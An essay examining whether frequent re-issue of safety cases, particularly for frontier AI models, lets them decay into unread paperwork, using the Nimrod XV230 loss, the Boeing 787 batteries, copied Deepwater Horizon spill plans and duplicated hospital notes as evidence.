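# How frequent re-issue can turn safety cases into paperwork

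## What a safety case is and when it becomes paperwork

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations, chemical plants, railways, military equipment and cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British offshore oil operators had to write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Since about 2024, companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also become interested in them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

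A reactor design stays much the same for decades, while an AI developer may release a new model every few months, each needing a new version of the safety case. One worry is that safety cases re-issued this often decay into templated text that no longer tests anything. Judging whether this worry is justified requires a clear idea of what a safety case contains and what would count as decay.

### The parts of a safety case

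The definition in common use comes from a British defence standard, which asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Three things make up such a case: claims (what the developer asserts), evidence (the tests, analyses and records behind the claims) and argument (why the evidence supports the claims). Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a small example, a pump that delivers insulin to patients. Cut down to two of its hazards, it looks like this:

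- **Top claim:** the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- **Sub-claim A:** the risk that the pump drives a patient's blood sugar too low is as low as reasonably practicable. *Evidence:* bench tests of dose accuracy across the pump's range, and a test in which engineers force the motor to run on and check that the pump cuts out.
- **Sub-claim B:** the risk that the pump lets a patient's blood sugar rise too high is as low as reasonably practicable. *Evidence:* tests in which engineers block the tube and time the alarm.

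Hawkins does not specify the evidence for the hazard claims, so the tests listed here are only illustrations. The argument from A and B to the top claim is that these are the hazards and the makers have dealt with each of them, so the pump is adequately safe. That holds only if the list of hazards is complete. In Hawkins's example, the makers' list left out allergic reactions to the materials, which experience with earlier pumps had revealed. This omission is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or its evidence. The makers then have to answer it, here by adding the hazard to the list and a new claim to the case.

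The example also shows why safety cases need re-issuing. The top claim covers one pump, identified in a design document, and one pattern of use, set out in the user's guide. If the pump gets a different motor, the old cut-out test may no longer be relevant to sub-claim A, even though the sentence reporting it would still seem fine to a reader.

### Who writes it and what it decides

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the three usual stages of a safety case. The developer writes the case, people who were not involved in writing it review it, and someone with authority, who may sit on the company's board or work for a regulator, decides whether to build, buy, license or release the system. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing the facility. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan,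 Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in these three industries in Britain, along with cars, civil aviation and defence, and found that regulators can typically withhold or withdraw permission to operate.

The regulator who reads a safety case has power over the outcome, so pleasing the regulator can easily become the document's whole purpose. Sujan and colleagues report that Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, believed a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that their system is safe, and only then satisfy the regulator.

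Safety cases for AI can have the same structure. Buhl and colleagues sketch one whose top claim is that a model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define, for illustration, as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such harm. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and experts' judgements about which abilities would be dangerous. The case allows a margin for expected improvements, such as a year of better prompting and tooling, and the developer has to prepare a new case once the model has used up that margin. Re-issue is therefore part of the design, and it happens sooner when progress is faster.

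Many industries use safety cases, but how well they work is not settled. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI, and warns that relying on them may create a false sense of safety.

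### A test for paperwork

Complaints about empty safety cases are old. Hawkins describes the "paperwork exercise" as the habit of treating the production of a document as the whole task, a phrase he takes from the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm and rubber-stamp. These descriptions mostly concern attitude, which is hard to check from outside. A sharper test is whether the document would have reached the same conclusion if the system had been unsafe. If so, it is paperwork, however long it is and however sincerely its writers worked.

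Sincere work can still fail the test. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, two of which failed dangerously in January 2013. The manufacturer had inspected every battery and run it through a CT scanner, looking for debris and for wrinkles in the windings, and it rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show either defect, so a battery with debris or wrinkles would have received the same clean scan as a good one. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found many defects.

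Rae and Alexander call this probative blindness, meaning that an activity gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Their definition is close to the test used here, except that they look for activities that leave an organisation's beliefs about safety unchanged. Read strictly, that would also include a thorough test that confirmed what everyone already rightly believed. The counterfactual question avoids this because it concerns what the activity would have shown if that belief had been wrong, regardless of the reader's prior opinion.

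The test has a natural mathematical form, a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{favourable document} \mid \text{system safe})}{P(\text{favourable document} \mid \text{system unsafe})}$$

The top line is the probability of a favourable document if the system is safe, and the bottom line is the probability of a favourable document if it is not. The ratio is the document's discriminating power. The further it rises above 1, the more a favourable document should increase the reader's confidence that the system is safe. A ratio of exactly 1 means that the document gives no information about safety. This approach is established in safety engineering. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends weighing each piece of evidence by comparing how likely it is under a claim and under the claim's negation, and traces the idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

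Suppose that, before reading anything, a company's board puts the odds that a new system is safe at 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. Under Bayes' rule, the board updates those odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Working safety case | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable document if the system is safe | 0.95 | 0.99 |
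| Chance of a favourable document if the system is unsafe | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.75 | 1.04 |
| Odds of safety after a favourable document | about 43 to 1 | about 9.4 to 1 |
| Confidence after a favourable document | about 98% | about 90% |

At the prior odds, 900 of every 1,000 systems are safe and 100 are unsafe. The working process passes 855 of the safe systems and 20 of the unsafe ones. The paperwork process passes 891 safe systems and 95 unsafe ones, so a board that relies on it approves nearly five times as many unsafe systems while feeling just as reassured.

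Safe systems pass slightly more often under the paperwork process (99%) than under the working one (95%). A product team with a launch date would see that as an improvement, because it means fewer false alarms and hardly any delays. An outsider also can't detect the decay by counting approvals. The paperwork process in the table approves about 99% of the systems it reviews, but the working process would approve about 94% of systems from a developer whose systems were safe 99 times in 100, so a long run of approvals could come from either process.

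A good safety case often improves a system before the case is published. Engineers writing a case for a pump may discover that its alarm is too slow, redesign the alarm, and then issue a favourable document about the improved pump. If one looked only at final versions, every document would be favourable and the process would seem worthless. The test must therefore apply to the system as it stood when the work began, and a draft that leads engineers to change the design counts as unfavourable.

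The numbers should not be read as precise. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting figures on these probabilities and think that rough grades of low, medium and high are enough to be useful. Their worked example needs no figures and bears directly on re-issue. It concerns a test oracle, which engineers use to decide whether the outcome of a test is correct. The evidence that the oracle is sound is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even a little, that validation provides no evidence about the changed part. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence zero weight.

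*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, observes that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more surprising or different it is, given the first. If writers were always going to carry a passage over from the last version, its reappearance is no surprise and should not change the reader's confidence.

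### The argument as a chain

The claim that frequent re-issue turns safety cases into paperwork joins several smaller claims:

1. A developer releases new versions more often, so a new safety case falls due more often.
2. Staff numbers do not keep up, so writers and reviewers have less time for each document.
3. Short of time, writers reuse the text of the previous version and its conclusion along with it.
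4. Reviewers, also short of time and facing text they have seen before, look less hard.
5. The document comes out favourable whether or not the system is safe.

The chain describes how the table's chance of a favourable document for an unsafe system might rise from 0.20 towards 0.95. It is plausible, but it fails if any one step does not hold. A new version that differs little from the old one may need less work, in which case spending less time on each document does no harm. A reviewer who knows the previous version well might also find what changed faster than a newcomer would. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that bespoke safety cases do not scale when model behaviour changes so quickly and the teams doing the work often lack formal experience, and proposes reusable skeletons of claims and arguments instead. Reusing a skeleton does not require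 copying the old conclusions, although a hurried writer may copy both.

Whether hurried writing leads to weak review probably depends most on who the reviewers are. Buhl and colleagues think a capable review body is essential, since without one errors and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) can badly distort safety cases. They also see a trade-off for developers, because more independent reviewers tend to have less time and hands-on expertise. A faster schedule would presumably make this trade-off worse.

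Rae and Alexander offer some support for the chain as a whole. They looked for common conditions behind probative blindness in four well-documented disasters and near-disasters. Their list includes strong prior belief in safety (which earlier safety work can create), ritualised compliance, and too little time to address any problems found. They add that organisations may draw up schedules on the assumption that safety work will never find a problem. These conditions resemble those of working to a release calendar. But Rae and Alexander offer them as cautious hypotheses, drawn with hindsight from large projects that went wrong, and they had no comparison group of projects that went well.

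Their cases also show that probative blindness can occur without frequent re-issue. The 787's battery assessment, for example, was not re-issued every few weeks. Finding that a frequently re-issued safety case is worthless would therefore not show that the frequency made it worthless. That would require a comparison with similar documents re-issued less often, and no study appears to have made one for AI safety cases. Each link can still be tested separately against evidence from industries that have written safety cases for much longer, as the following sections do.

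## Nimrod: a safety case written as a paperwork exercise

The phrase "paperwork exercise" arose from the loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, a patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine why the aircraft was lost and why a safety case completed the year before had missed the danger. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after two years' work, and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary. Like the Boeing 787's battery assessment, the Nimrod's safety case did not have to keep up with a release schedule, so its failures can occur without frequent re-issue.

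### The fire

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the loss of the Nimrod XV230 on 2 September 2006. The aircraft was on a routine mission over Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, and had recently refuelled in mid-air when two warnings came almost together, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The crew could not have controlled the fire, because it broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

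An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably caught fire on a hot pipe, and Haddon-Cave agreed. The pipe, the cross-feed duct, carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* explains that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions by the aircraft's manufacturers: fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system fed from it in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. He thought the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling, and the next most likely was a leaking pipe coupling.

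### How the safety case was made

From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The case was retrospective, since the aircraft had been flying for three decades when work began.

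BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod in service was BAE's customer and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, and Hazard H73, the fire risk from the cross-feed duct, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had misled its customer into thinking the task was complete, and had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained. For many of them, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work.

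Either of the other two organisations could have noticed this by reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and it had handed management of the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had no part in drawing up the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

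The ministry's team then assessed how serious the outstanding hazards were and graded H73 "Tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, later said it had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable". Army Technology reports that he accepted the rating should have been higher, which would have triggered further action.

Haddon-Cave's Review attributes the third phase of the safety case to the ministry's team, so his 2017 speech simplifies when it describes the case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturers. This affects the lessons of the accident, because BAE left the fatal hazard unassessed, but government staff made the final, wrong judgement about it.

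The Nimrod's safety case came out favourable although the aircraft was unsafe. This alone is weak evidence that the case was a paperwork exercise, since even a good process will sometimes approve an unsafe system. The way it was approved is much stronger evidence. QinetiQ signed without reading the reports, so nothing BAE wrote in them could have changed its decision. The information needed to stop the process was already available, because BAE's own hazard analysis had at least partly identified the problem and listed H73 as unfinished.

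### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore meant recording what people thought they already knew. Skipping the reports would seem a sensible use of time to anyone who assumed this.

The assumption had some basis, since thirty years of flying is evidence that an aircraft rarely explodes. But it is much weaker evidence about a rare combination of events, such as fuel reaching a hot duct in one particular bay, especially when conditions are changing. Between 1969 and 2005 the Nimrod gained new equipment, aged and, from the late 1990s, flew more intensively. Haddon-Cave describes its history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as a case of "normalisation of deviance", meaning that people grew used to a fault because it had not yet caused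 a disaster.

New evidence did not change the assumption either. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct in the cooling system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture directly concerned the hardware behind H73, so it should have led someone to reopen the grading.

The assumption also shaped how the case was prepared. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* cites Haddon-Cave's description of the case as "archaeological". The people preparing it dug up design data and other historical documents when they should have analysed the aircraft afresh. Old design documents record what the designers intended, so they were a poor place to look for design mistakes.

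### Pressure from elsewhere

The Review attributes only part of this to complacency. Its thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes an organisation with too much else to do. In 1998 an RAF review team warned that the Nimrod force was short of staff, losing experience and facing growing demands with shrinking resources. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then set its logistics organisation a target of cutting output costs by 20% by 2005/06, and reorganised it repeatedly.

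The Nimrod team had to deliver its share of the savings and reorganisation while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also had to keep old aircraft flying longer than planned because their replacement was late. The Review reports that people called the team leader's job "awesome", and that Baber felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior oversight above him. Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, but did not excuse them.

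The Nimrod example supports the later steps from frequent release to paperwork, in which people who are short of time stop reading documents and approve them anyway. It doesn't support the first steps, in which a growing number of safety cases causes the shortage. The Nimrod team had one safety case to produce over four years, and spent its time on other things. An AI developer's safety staff could also be short of time, whatever the release schedule, if they also handle launches, incidents and requests from regulators.

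### Twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave's terms of reference also covered how the ministry and others compiled safety cases generally. He concluded that the military safety case system had lost its way, and his 2017 speech lists the twelve shortcomings he found:

1. Safety cases are too long and repetitive, often so that the authors can justify an invoice.
2. Their language is so obscure that readers struggle to understand them.
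3. Writers give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
4. Cases for old equipment are often little more than archaeology, a collection of design and compliance records from decades past.
5. Project teams routinely outsource the work to consultants who may never have seen the equipment.
6. Operators and maintainers, who know the equipment best, contribute too little.
7. The cost is out of proportion to the risks or modifications at issue.
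8. Writers describe an aircraft as its designers drew it, and ignore how it has aged.
9. Writers work only to comply with a rule, using the same mechanical format each time, and tend to give the answer that the customer wants.
10. Auditors look at the process of producing a case and not at its substance.
11. The cases are self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argue that the equipment is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
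12. Once complete, the cases sit on a shelf, and nobody uses them to keep track of hazards.

Many of these complaints were older than the Nimrod inquiry. Haddon-Cave points to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which published its reports from 2001. Witnesses to that inquiry complained about bureaucratic documents, reliance on outside consultants and superficial audits. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. He thought they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

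Haddon-Cave warned about Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that engineers use to lay out a safety argument. It starts from the top claim, usually that the system is safe, and branches down to the evidence. He worried that people would begin with the conclusion and fill in the boxes beneath it. He had also seen such diagrams that were several yards long, and thought their complexity gave readers false comfort.

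The list has some limits as evidence because it is the judgement of one well-informed investigator, and he does not say in his speech how many safety cases had each fault. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, says the Review found these problems in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases. That leaves open how many were sound and whether the sound ones had anything in common.

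### Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them provided it brought them in-house and slimmed them down. His six principles for safety cases form the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Front-line operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing the cases. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case covering its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.

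Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case", to remind people that the document was about managing risk and not about assuming safety. The defence standard defined it as a case that a system is safe, but he proposed "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He shared the view of John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that no system is absolutely safe, so a case should argue that the system's risks are under control and show where work remains.

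This makes some sense beyond the change of label. If the top claim is that an aircraft is safe, an open hazard embarrasses the writers and keeps them from finishing, whereas in a list of risks and what people are doing about them, it is an ordinary entry. H73 might have stayed visible for longer in such a list. However, someone could still have graded it "Tolerable", and calling the document a risk case would not make reviewers read it.

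The government accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech. In 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for military flying. But the new name for safety cases does not seem to have taken hold. The Authority's manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, still refers to "safety cases", though its chapter on common pitfalls draws on the Nimrod case. Outside the military, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) gives Britain's nuclear inspectors an appendix on the Review's list of shortcomings.

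The SHAPED principles would have mixed effects on a team that re-issues its safety case often. Shorter documents take less time to write and read, but writing them in-house with help from operators takes more staff time, which is scarce on a fast schedule.

### Disagreements with the Review

BAE said in a statement that the cause of the fire "will never finally be determined", as reported in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The physical evidence was poor because enemy presence cut short the investigation of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the United States Air Force Safety Center both confirmed the Board of Inquiry's main conclusions. The coroner disagreed about the source of the fuel, but Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's view as improbable.

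Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230 is true only if the cross-feed duct was the ignition source and the ministry would have fixed or isolated it in time. The second condition is likely but not certain. His claim that the safety case was bad holds even if neither condition is met, because H73 was a serious hazard that BAE had not properly assessed and the ministry's team had graded too low. Baber, who had good reason to defend the grading, has said that it was wrong.

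Others question the Review's account of the organisational causes. A critic's website, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, argues that the savings Haddon-Cave blamed had little or no effect on airworthiness, and that three successive cuts of 28% to the direct airworthiness budget had begun in 1991, well before the period he criticised. Aerossurance, which is sympathetic to the Review overall, thinks Haddon-Cave gave weak support for his claim that business principles contributed to the accident. If the critics are right, time pressure on the Nimrod team in 2001–2005 explains less than the Review suggests, and a longer decline in the ministry's engineering skills may explain more. These criticisms do not affect the evidence that people signed documents without reading them.

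### What frequent release could reproduce

The Nimrod safety case took four years, while an AI developer may have to produce one within weeks, for a model that few people outside the company have used. The failures of the Nimrod case are relevant to AI developers only where a fast schedule could plausibly create the same conditions.

Of the Nimrod team's mistakes, developers could most easily repeat that of assuming from the start that the system is safe. The Nimrod team were confident because the aircraft had flown for 30 years, and a developer's staff can become confident because they approved the previous model and it then seemed to cause no harm. A fast schedule builds up such a record quickly, but the record would be weaker than the Nimrod's, because each model would have spent only a few months in use and the next model is a different system. The Nimrod's record at least concerned the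 same aircraft. So developers have less excuse than the RAF did for treating past success as proof, though they might feel just as confident.

Rushed work is also a risk with frequent release, but the Nimrod case shows that a long timetable does not prevent it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed phases and cut corners in a project lasting nearly four years, and he blamed poor planning and management. A team with a launch date in three weeks would be rushed even if it had planned well, and would have no spare time to return to the hazards it had left open. This is probably the clearest way frequent release could make the Nimrod's problems worse.

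Audits that look only at process seem likely to become more common as the number of documents grows. Checking that a safety case has all its sections and signatures is quick and needs no expert, while checking whether the argument holds takes much longer and has to be repeated whenever the system changes. Reviewers with more documents than they can read can keep up only the quick check. An independent adviser gives no protection if the adviser does not read the reports, as happened with the Nimrod.

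The effect of frequent re-issue on outsourcing is less clear. A developer that is short of staff might hire consultants to write its safety cases, and they could then make the mistakes Haddon-Cave criticised. But consultants need time to learn a system, and a company that needs a new document every few months may find it cheaper to employ its own writers. An in-house team that only writes documents and has little contact with the engineers could end up as remote from the system as an outside firm.

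The problems caused by the Nimrod's age mostly do not carry over to AI models. The people who wrote its safety case had to reconstruct decisions from the 1960s and 1970s out of old records, for an aircraft with worn parts and a fuel system that had leaked. The people who trained an AI model a few months ago usually still work for the company and can answer questions about it. Their records should be recent, though they may be incomplete if the work was hurried.

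Frequent re-issue might even cure one of the twelve shortcomings. Haddon-Cave complained about safety cases that nobody opened again, and in his 2017 speech he asked for "living" documents that are constantly maintained. A developer that revises its case for each release has a regular occasion to reread it. If the Nimrod team had been due to re-issue its case a few months after the duct ruptured on XV227, someone would have had an obvious reason to revisit H73. It is doubtful that they would have done so, given how the same people handled the original reports, but re-issue would have given them a second chance to get the hazard right, which a single retrospective case does not.

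The Review's closest evidence on repetition is its ninth shortcoming, the mechanical format that writers kept reusing. In this respect, the ministry's safety cases as a group resemble a release series more than the Nimrod's own case does, because the same kind of author produced the same kind of document many times. But the documents covered different pieces of equipment and were not successive versions of a single case. Haddon-Cave also did not compare repetitive cases with original ones, so the Review cannot show whether the format made writers careless or careless writers found it convenient.

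## Templates and copied text

Copied text does harm when a sentence stays in a safety case after the evidence for it no longer applies. This can happen without anyone lying or making an obvious mistake. Haddon-Cave objected to the mechanical format of military safety cases, but reusing a format does no harm in itself.

### How a claim outlives its evidence

Suppose a developer releases three versions of an AI model within a year. Before releasing version 1, engineers give the model 40 exercises in breaking into a computer network, with a two-hour limit on each. It completes 2 of them. In the safety case, the developer claims that "the model cannot break into a network without expert help" and cites the test report.

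Version 2 comes four months later. It has had more training and is better at using software tools. The safety team has three weeks, and repeating the exercises would take two. The writer opens the old safety case, changes the name and date, adds whatever new results the team has, and leaves the sentence about networks unchanged. Four months after that, a different writer prepares the safety case for version 3. She finds the sentence in the version 2 document, assumes it is an established finding, and cites that document as its source.

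| Version released | Claim about networks | Evidence cited | Version the engineers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The model cannot break into a network without expert help" | Test report, 2 of 40 exercises completed | 1 |
| 2 | Same sentence | Same test report | 1 |
| 3 | Same sentence | Safety case for version 2 | 1 |

The copied wording stays the same, but "the model" refers to a different system each time. Suppose engineers tested version 1 and were 95% confident that it lacked an ability. If each new version has a 10% chance of gaining the ability when the one before lacked it, and no version loses it, the old test supports about 86% confidence that version 2 lacks the ability and about 77% for version 3.

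Releasing smaller updates more often makes this loss harder to notice. When each change is small, keeping the old sentence looks reasonable every time, and no release is the obvious moment to repeat the test. The loss would not happen any faster, because each update would be less likely to bring the new ability, and the loss over a year would depend on how much the model had changed in total.

A reader of the version 2 safety case could open the test report and see that it names a different model. A reader of version 3 has to open two documents to find this out, which an outsider may be unable to do if the developer published only the latest one. If the score "2 of 40" appears in successive documents, probably nobody ran the exercises again, since even the same model might complete 1 or 3 on a second attempt. The version 3 document omits both the score and the two-hour limit, so its readers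 cannot ask whether two hours is still a sensible limit for a model that customers leave running all day.

The writer of version 2's safety case could have kept the sentence honestly by adding a claim that version 2 is no better at breaking into networks than version 1, and supporting that claim with a few of the exercises. In *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid proposed something similar for ordinary software, extending a safety case from one application to another by analysing what has changed between them.

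Evidence can also go out of date even when nobody re-issues the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many AI applications rely on a model from another company, which may change it without notice. The application's safety case then describes an earlier version of the system. A regular re-issue would help here, as long as the writer checked which model the application now uses.

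### Why writers reuse text

Safety cases are expensive to write. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, reports that stricter certification standards were already making them larger, more complex and more costly by the mid-1990s. Much of the text also stays true from one version to the next. A description of how a company's review board works does not need rewriting every quarter, and new wording may prompt reviewers to ask what has changed.

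*Safety Case Patterns*, by Kelly and McDermid, describes how engineers have long reused arguments informally by cutting and pasting from earlier projects. It lists six problems with this habit, two of which explain the network example. An argument that held in one setting may rest on assumptions that fail in another, and nobody keeps track of where an argument has been repeated, so a faulty one can spread. The other four are more about waste. For instance, writers miss chances to reuse good arguments, and nobody records why an argument worked.

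Their alternative is the safety case pattern, which they had already presented in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse* (1997). They took the idea from software designers, who had taken it from the architect Christopher Alexander. A safety case pattern is an outline of an argument with blanks for the particulars. It comes with notes on what the argument is for, what a writer needs to know before using it, and where it should not be used. Someone who pastes a paragraph from an old safety case gets the conclusion without these notes.

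One pattern they work through is for arguing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. It sorts a system's hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible. For every tolerable hazard, the writer has to support three claims:

- The hazard is unavoidable, because it comes with something useful.
- The makers have taken measures to reduce the risk.
- Reducing it further would cost out of proportion to the benefit.

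A symbol marks each claim as unfinished until the writer supports it.

The ministry graded the Nimrod's fire hazard, H73, as "Tolerable". Under the pattern, that grade would have required support for three more claims, including that further work on the hot-air duct was not worth the money. But a pattern can only make a gap visible, and careful readers of BAE's reports could already see this one.

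Patterns also depend on which arguments people choose to preserve. Kelly and McDermid want to capture approaches that have succeeded, including "successful certification approaches". They define a successful argument in one place as correct, comprehensive and convincing, and in another as convincing, well argued and easily understood. An argument could meet the second definition and be wrong. Writers who draw on a library of accepted arguments might therefore learn only what regulators accept, unless someone also checks how the systems performed.

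### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

The best-known example of copied safety text comes from the oil industry. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well beneath it leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for months. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for their spill plans. A spill plan describes what a company will do after an accident, so it is not a safety case, but it has a similar role. The companies submitted the plans when they applied to drill, and the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, approved every one, the Portland Press Herald reported.

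According to the transcript of its hearing, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010), the House Energy and Commerce Committee found that one contractor, The Response Group, had written all five plans, each more than 500 pages long. Four discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. At least two companies listed a Dr Lutz as an expert contact, although he had died in 2005, four years before they filed their plans. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, put the overlap between the plans at 90% but did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

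BP's plan also gave defunct phone numbers for offices that rescue stranded marine mammals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from PEER, a group that represents public environmental employees, noted that the web address for one equipment supplier led to a Japanese home shopping site. PEER suspected that the walruses came from plans for the Arctic, while Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the hearing that they came from a broader study of marine mammals. In either case, nobody had adapted the text to the Gulf.

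The plans' sections on stopping an undersea blowout mattered more than the references to walruses, which did no damage themselves. In those sections, BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips all used the same sentence, apart from the company name, promising to "assemble a team of technical experts". PEER observed that BP's plan contained no discussion of how to stop a deep-water blowout. BP also stated in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. By the time of the hearing, it was collecting about 15,000 barrels a day from a leak that might have exceeded 40,000.

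The executives had a partial defence. Tillerson said that regulations prescribed much of what the plans contained, and John Watson of Chevron said that his company had followed the regulator's guidelines. Accurate plans would also have overlapped in places, because the companies relied on the same contractors and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Mississippi. But rules about a plan's contents do not explain why plans listed a phone number for an expert who had died.

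James Mulva of ConocoPhillips offered the explanation that the plans needed updating more often. This runs against the worry about frequent re-issue, since more updates would have given someone more chances to remove Dr Lutz. But BP dated its plan 30 June 2009, so whoever prepared it could have removed him then and did not. Updating more often helps only if the person doing it checks the old text.

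This case shows that a regulator can approve copied text with obvious errors in it. It provides little evidence about release schedules, because the text was copied between companies, not from one version of a plan to the next. The similarity of the plans also helped to expose them. The committee had requested them only the week before the hearing, but its staff could find the shared passages by comparing the documents.

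### Copying in medical records

Hospitals provide better evidence on documents that people have to rewrite often. Doctors write a new progress note on each ward patient every day, and each note has to be complete. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured how much of this writing was new, using all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program counted any run of ten consecutive words as duplicate if it had already appeared in the same patient's record.

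By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. About 54% of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier writing and the rest from someone else's. The true share of duplicates may be higher, because the program could not detect paraphrase. Some text that appeared to come from other authors may have come from shared templates.

Staff seem to copy more text when they have to update a note often. Doctors' progress notes and nurses' care plans, which staff update at least daily, were mostly duplicate text. Records of single events, such as phone calls and operations, had much less. Operation notes are long, so length alone does not explain the copying. But the daily notes also had to be comprehensive, and the study cannot separate the effect of that requirement from the effect of frequency. Safety cases usually have to be comprehensive too, which makes them more comparable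 to the daily notes.

The share of duplicate text also rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method. The collection starts in January 2015, so the program had few earlier notes to compare with those from 2015, but five years of notes to compare with those from 2020. The hospitals also changed their inpatient record system during the period. The contrast between daily notes and records of single events is better evidence than this trend that frequency encourages copying.

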